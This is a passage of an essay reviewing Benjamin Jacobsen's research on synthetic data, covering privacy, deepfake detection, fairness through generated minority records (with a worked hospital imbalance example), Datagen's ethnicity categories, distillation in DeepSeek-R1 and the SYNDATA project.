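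Susser and Seeman also go further than Jacobsen on what privacy is for. A dataset may hide everyone's identity and still help a company build a system that tracks its employees and predicts when they will organise. They worry that such a system will attract less scrutiny if its makers can say they trained it on synthetic data.

Since Jacobsen wrote, diffusion models have largely replaced GANs, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes were the leading image generators for a long time. The change did not solve the privacy problem, since Carlini and colleagues recovered training pictures from diffusion models and found them less private than GANs. ALGOSOC also added case studies during the project, and CORDIS's *Algorithmic Societies* lists both GANs and transformer models, the kind behind ChatGPT, among them. Jacobsen's argument about risk still holds fairly well, because a company can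 make the same promises about data from any generator.

### Deepfakes and world models

People often associate GANs with deepfakes, the subject of two of Jacobsen's other articles. In *The tensions of deepfakes*, Jacobsen and Simpson argue that overemphasizing the power of deepfakes can hide existing conflicts over images. They examine bodies, politics and ideas of objectivity, and describe deepfakes as both a break with earlier image politics and a continuation of it. They do not think software for detecting and verifying images can resolve these conflicts. In *Deepfakes and the promise of algorithmic detectability* (2024), Jacobsen develops this point and argues that detection falls short of what its supporters promise.

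Jacobsen has a good argument against relying on detectors alone, but not against building them. If someone makes a fake sexual video of a colleague, she is humiliated even if a detector labels it as fake within a minute and everyone who watches it knows it is fabricated. Detection would help much more against a forged recording of a candidate on the eve of an election, because there the harm depends on people believing the recording.

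*A world model*, his 2024 article with the Durham group, is about generative AI more broadly. The title comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who wants AI systems to have an internal model of how the world works so that they can handle unfamiliar situations. Amoore and colleagues reply that generative models already produce a model of the world, and with it a way of governing.

Their argument starts from a generative model's ability to estimate the distribution of its training data without labels. Officials can therefore act on patterns that nobody has labelled, such as tendencies in the records of patients or welfare recipients. They connect this with three other features of generative AI: it compresses data in a way that reveals hidden patterns, it breaks up sequences and processes the parts in parallel, and developers can adapt a generally trained model to new tasks.

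The main example is a demonstration video from Palantir, an American software company. An operator monitoring Eastern Europe receives an alert about unusual military activity and asks a language model for three courses of action. The model generates three options, which are an air strike, long-range artillery and a tactical team. Amoore and colleagues object that reducing the possibilities to three options excludes others, and they ask what distribution a model would need to learn before it suggested de-escalation. They have similar worries about healthcare, where Palantir won a £350 million contract for a National Health Service data platform in 2023.

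The question about de-escalation is a good one, but the video is poor evidence that the model's training excluded it. The operator had asked for three ways "to target this enemy equipment", which ruled out de-escalation. Asking the same system how to avoid a fight would be a better test.

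## Synthetic data, fairness and difference: the work at York since 2023

Since returning to York, Jacobsen has turned from the promise that synthetic data are risk-free to the promise that they are fair. In two articles for *Theory, Culture & Society*, he asks what happens when engineers find too few people from a group in their data and generate synthetic records to fill the gap. In 2024 he argued that these records change the dataset they were meant to complete. In 2025 he added that developers now seek differences between people, provided a model can use them.

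### The synthetic supplement

Jacobsen takes the idea of a supplement from Derrida's *Of Grammatology* (1967). Many Western philosophers treated speech as the original and writing as a mere record of it. Derrida noticed that Rousseau distrusted writing as deceptive but also relied on it to recover what speech had lost, which suggested that speech was incomplete from the start. Derrida also pointed out that the French word *supplément* can mean either an extra added to something already complete or a replacement for something missing.

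Jacobsen applies this to machine learning, arguing that synthetic records alter a dataset without ever completing it. Few engineers would dispute the first point, since they add records in order to change the dataset. His claim that the dataset always remains incomplete is more contentious, and he supports it with interviews and an artwork.

The article quotes five online interviews from June and July 2022, with staff of synthetic data companies in the United States, Austria and Israel and with medical data scientists in Britain. The most detailed account came from an epidemiologist whose team used software to check which ethnic groups had too few cases for the prediction the team wanted to make. If there were too few Chinese patients, the team sampled the real ones and generated more records from them. Jacobsen could have made more of the epidemiologist's remark that the software found such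 groups "without making any assumptions", since someone had already chosen ethnicity as the variable, settled the list of groups and decided how many cases were enough.

He does object, citing Thao Phan and Scott Wark, that neural networks can sort people by race through correlations in other data, even when nobody gave them racial categories. A lender could balance its records by ethnicity and still have a model that uses surname and postcode together as a proxy for ethnicity.

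Jacobsen sees the same faith in supplements in *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru introduced a set of faces from 1,270 people, balanced by skin type. The comparison doesn't work well because, in the sentence he quotes, Buolamwini and Gebru offer the faces for benchmarking. Benchmarking with a balanced set measures a model's errors for each group without changing the model.

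### A worked example of class imbalance

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients and wants a model to predict who will have a complication after surgery. Only 50 of the patients belong to a minority group, and ten of them had the complication. Its engineers train a generator on the 50 records and add 900 synthetic ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minority records | 50 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,900 |
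| Minority share of the training data | 5% | 50% |
| Training accuracy of a model that is wrong about the whole minority and right about everyone else | 95% | 50% |
| Real minority patients | 50 | 50 |
| Real minority patients who had the complication | 10 | 10 |

Before the change, a model could get every minority case wrong and still look very accurate. Afterwards, the same failure would drastically lower its score, so training discourages it much more strongly. This helps, but the engineers could get the same balance by counting each real minority record 19 times. Beyond that, the generator adds variation among the copies, which is useful only if it resembles the variation among real patients.

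The hospital has also learned nothing new about the minority. Ten complications in 50 patients is a rate of 20%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. If the engineers mistook all 950 records for real patients, they would narrow that range to about 18% to 23%, even though they still had data on only 50 people. If one in a hundred people in the group reacts badly to a common anaesthetic, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 did. A generator trained only on their records would then have no data on the reaction.

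One of the medical researchers Jacobsen interviewed made much the same point: "We can't create knowledge from nothing if there's no underlying signal". Jacobsen uses the remark to support his view that some gaps can't be filled, but it supports that view only for generators trained solely on the hospital's own records. A generator also trained on the records of a million patients elsewhere could supply some of the missing information, though the engineers would need to check that those patients resembled the hospital's.

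The balanced dataset, in which half the patients belong to the minority, also does not match the patient population of a real hospital. Jacobsen raises this issue with IBM's Diversity in Faces, a 2019 dataset that the company promoted as more balanced than earlier ones, and asks what population it is meant to represent.

### Ridler's tulips

For *Myriads (Tulips)* (2018), the artist Anna Ridler photographed thousands of tulips in the Netherlands and labelled them herself. She wanted to avoid the imbalances of standard image datasets, so she kept the colours in equal proportions, at 20% each. She then trained a GAN on the photographs, and 80% of the tulips it generated were red, which she could not fully explain.

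Jacobsen concludes that balanced training data do not guarantee balanced output, and a single counterexample is enough to show that. But one artwork is weak evidence for his claim that a model "will always generate outputs in excess" of what engineers add to it. Ridler was making art with the tulips, not filling a gap in another model's training data. An engineer who needed equal colours could discard most of the red ones, or train a separate generator for each colour, as Frid-Adar and colleagues did for each kind of liver lesion.

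Jacobsen's argument is stronger for generated faces than for tulips. Tulips are easy to sort because people mostly agree on which ones are red, but an engineer who tried to correct the ethnic mix of a set of generated faces would first have to decide the ethnicity of people who do not exist.

More broadly, Jacobsen criticises people who treat ethics as something to add to a finished technology. He compares synthetic data with the Human Genome Diversity Project of the 1990s, where, according to Jenny Reardon, committees treated ethics as a task to be done alongside the science. He writes that frameworks of AI ethics and governance "are necessary", but he doubts that any procedure can discharge people's responsibility to one another.

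### From homophily to heterophily

The 2025 article starts from Wendy Hui Kyong Chun's book *Discriminating Data* (2021). Chun criticises the principle of homophily, which holds that "similarity breeds connection". A platform built on this principle will keep introducing people to others like themselves, and so help to produce the segregation it assumes. Chun also criticises the idea that erasing visible markers of difference will cure discrimination. Some recruitment companies make a similar promise when they advertise software blind to gender and ethnicity.

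Jacobsen sees the opposite tendency in synthetic data, which he calls heterophily. Developers generate more varied combinations of ethnicity, age and gender for a model to learn from, instead of hiding these attributes from it. This is a useful observation about training, but most of Chun's argument still holds, because a company could train a model on extremely varied faces and then use it to group each person with others who look similar.

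He divides heterophily into three parts. The first is "disentanglement", which means separating the attributes of an example so that engineers can change one without changing the others. Microsoft researchers wrote that, with perfect control, "the output image should only change with respect to that attribute". Glasses are a simple case, because the face behind them stays the same.

Ethnicity is harder to detach, and Datagen's catalogue is probably Jacobsen's best evidence of that. It offered customers seven options: African, East African, Hispanic, Mediterranean, North European, Southeast Asian and South Asian. Jacobsen objects that these are stereotypes, and that the menu treats race as a setting with no connection to power. The list is also inconsistent, with an entry for East Africans but none for East Asians. A customer could order 10,000 faces of each type, and so have a balanced dataset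 by Datagen's categories, without getting any faces meant to look Japanese.

### Beards, goats and smartphone cameras

Once engineers can separate attributes, they can recombine them, which Jacobsen calls "compositionality". Gal Chechik, a director of AI research at NVIDIA, explained in a 2021 talk that a vision model may recognise goats and trees but fail to recognise goats in a tree. Training it on unfamiliar combinations should reduce such failures.

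Jacobsen's main example is ConfigNet, a face generator from Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge. The model represents each face as a list of numbers, with a separate part for each attribute, such as head pose or facial hair. Its makers could therefore give a beard to a woman or a child by changing the numbers for facial hair, although the training set had no such faces. They called these combinations "outside the distribution of the training set".

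Jacobsen connects this phrase with Michel Foucault's figure of the monster, who breaks a social boundary and so confirms where it lies. He worries that generating such faces reinforces ideas of who is normal and turns people who are different into a technical problem. But "outside the distribution" here means only that the training set lacked examples. Some real women have beards, and a passport gate trained without such faces might reject them. They would benefit if engineers added such faces to the training set. The passages Jacobsen quotes also show only that the Microsoft team could make the images, not that anyone trained a recognition system on them.

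His more troubling example comes from another Microsoft team, which used synthetic data to train a model to measure vital signs by camera. The team reported that training on darker skin made the model more robust, "perhaps because the task is harder". People with dark skin presumably benefit too. But a company that values their faces only as harder training data would have no reason to keep adding them once the model's overall score stopped improving.

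The last part, "normativity", concerns what developers think a dataset ought to look like. In a 2022 white paper, Datagen advised customers to "reflect the task, not the world", because the world is biased and their models shouldn't be. The company wanted training data to uniformly cover ethnicities, ages, genders, lighting scenarios and types of smartphone camera. Jacobsen calls the result "uniformly biased" and objects that it treats ethnicity as the same kind of variable as camera type. He compares the generated people to Slavoj Žižek's examples of coffee without caffeine and beer without alcohol, because their difference is harmless and can't cause friction.

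Datagen's list makes sense for finding errors, since a dim room and an unfamiliar face can both cause recognition to fail. It is a poor guide to which errors matter, because a person can turn on a light if a system fails to recognise them in the dark but has no similar remedy if it fails because of their skin.

There is also no agreed standard for judging data like Datagen's. *Synthetic data as meaningful data. On Responsibility in data ecosystems* reports no consensus on what counts as high quality, although researchers have many measures of fidelity and utility. A uniform set of faces would score badly on fidelity to a real population but might still be very useful for training.

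Jacobsen ends with a worry about what Amoore calls "the unattributable", whatever in a person escapes classification. If engineers can generate any missing attribute, they can claim that their model accounts for everybody, and people who object to being classified at all will find it harder to be heard. *Generating reality and silencing debate*, by Helm and colleagues, makes a similar charge in its title and calls synthetic data a "discursive device" in its subtitle. Jacobsen focuses more on what generated examples do inside a model, though he too fears that companies will use claims of fairness to deflect criticism.

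### Do the added data make models fairer?

Jacobsen's two articles do not rule out that synthetic data can reduce unfair errors. In the hospital example, suppose the original model missed 40% of complications in the minority and 10% in the majority. If the added records cut the minority figure to 25% and left the majority figure unchanged, the gap would fall from 30 percentage points to 15. The engineers would have altered the dataset, as Jacobsen says, and minority patients would be better off.

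He reports some evidence of this kind in a note to the 2025 article. In 2023 Google researchers found that a model using synthetic images scored 22.8% on a fairness measure for a group labelled "East Asian Male", while CLIP, a widely used image model, scored 0.4%. The improvement is large, but the new score still looks poor. Jacobsen gives no figure for the groups the models served best, so the note is not enough to show how much the gap between groups changed.

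The hospital would struggle to tell whether the synthetic data had helped. With only ten real complications in the minority, it could not reliably distinguish a model that misses 40% of them from one that misses 25%, and any patients it set aside for testing could not be used for training. Testing on synthetic patients would be easier, and *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) describes researchers generating test cases for other purposes, such as checking models for harmful behaviour. But if the test patients came from the same generator as the training records, the model could do well on them by learning the generator's mistakes.

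If a well-made measurement did show a smaller gap, Jacobsen would probably reply as he does in the note that reports the Google study, where he warns of a "slippage" between higher accuracy and an ethical project of recognition. In the main text he calls criticism of poor representation "valuable and necessary" but insufficient, because it leads people to ask only for better representation. This reply is persuasive for facial recognition. If the police had a system that worked equally well on everyone, they would wrongly stop fewer people from minorities, but they could also follow those people more easily at a protest, so equal accuracy doesn't settle whether the police should have the system. The reply is much less persuasive in the hospital, where most patients would want the model to detect their complication.

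### Distillation and DeepSeek-R1

In their 2026 article, Jacobsen and Beer turn from generated people to generated answers. Distillation uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", as Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* explains. The teacher might, for example, write solutions to thousands of mathematics problems. These solutions, which engineers then use to train the student, are synthetic data in Jacobsen's sense.

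DeepSeek's R1 drew attention in early 2025 because the company, then little known, said the model rivalled the chatbots of much more famous companies. Beer and Jacobsen argue that the concept of distillation was central to how DeepSeek presented R1 and to the model's impact. They say the concept seems to offer "power without scale". They also examine how the R1 paper uses reasoning benchmarks to validate the effect of distillation.

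"Power without scale" describes the student model better than the whole process, since someone first has to build the teacher model. The point about benchmarks is promising. If developers define reasoning as a score on a set of problems, a student that matches its teacher's score has, by definition, acquired its teacher's reasoning. Unfamiliar kinds of problems would better test whether it had acquired that reasoning.

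Beer and Jacobsen also claim that the concept shapes planning and expectations across AI. A close reading of one paper can show how DeepSeek wanted people to understand distillation, but evidence about planning would have to come from other developers, such as what they changed after R1 appeared.

### SYNDATA

SYNDATA will study synthetic data on a much larger scale than Jacobsen's articles have. CORDIS's *Synthetic data and its societal ethics* calls it the first large-scale, systematic social science study of the subject, while the University of York's *New project to investigate societal consequences of using synthetic data* (2025) calls it "one of the first".

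Its three objectives follow from the earlier work, according to the University of York's *Benjamin Jacobsen*. The first is to determine whether synthetic data merely derive from real data or are something new, which matters for privacy and copyright. The second is to study how generating data about minorities changes ideas of diversity and discrimination. The third is to examine the effects on real people, including how they can contest a model whose makers say synthetic data have made it fairer.

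Starting Grants like SYNDATA's are worth €1.5 million each, and 478 of 3,928 proposals succeeded in the 2025 round, according to the University of Oxford's *Outstanding early-career researchers awarded European Research Council funding to launch their ideas* (2025). The University of York advertised two 36-month research associate posts, starting between October 2026 and January 2027. It also offered one doctoral place for 2026/27, in its *ERC SYNDATA PhD Studentship*. Most of the research is still to come, because the associates' start dates are so recent.

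The team will use interviews, observation, online ethnography and archives, and will read computer science papers. It will still depend on computer scientists for measurements of error gaps.

Jacobsen's public comments on AI ethics make similar points to his articles. When York announced the project in September 2025, he said that part of the "allure" of synthetic data was their promise to address ethical problems with real data, such as poor racial and gender representation. He added that they "intervene in our understanding" of bias, fairness and algorithmic injustice. CREATE's *#3 Critical AI Seminar Series* (2023) had already announced an online talk by him on the politics of synthetic data for an Amsterdam humanities programme, and CCCB's *Benjamin Jacobsen* lists him as a participant in a Barcelona programme on AI ethics and policy.

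SYNDATA's case studies are biometrics, including facial recognition, and the detection of ammunition. Ammunition is a good choice because it will test how far his argument extends beyond pictures of people. Most of his objections to Datagen's catalogue do not apply to a synthetic image of a shell, which doesn't depict anyone's ethnicity or invade anyone's privacy. The risk is that the model will fail to detect a real shell and endanger people nearby.
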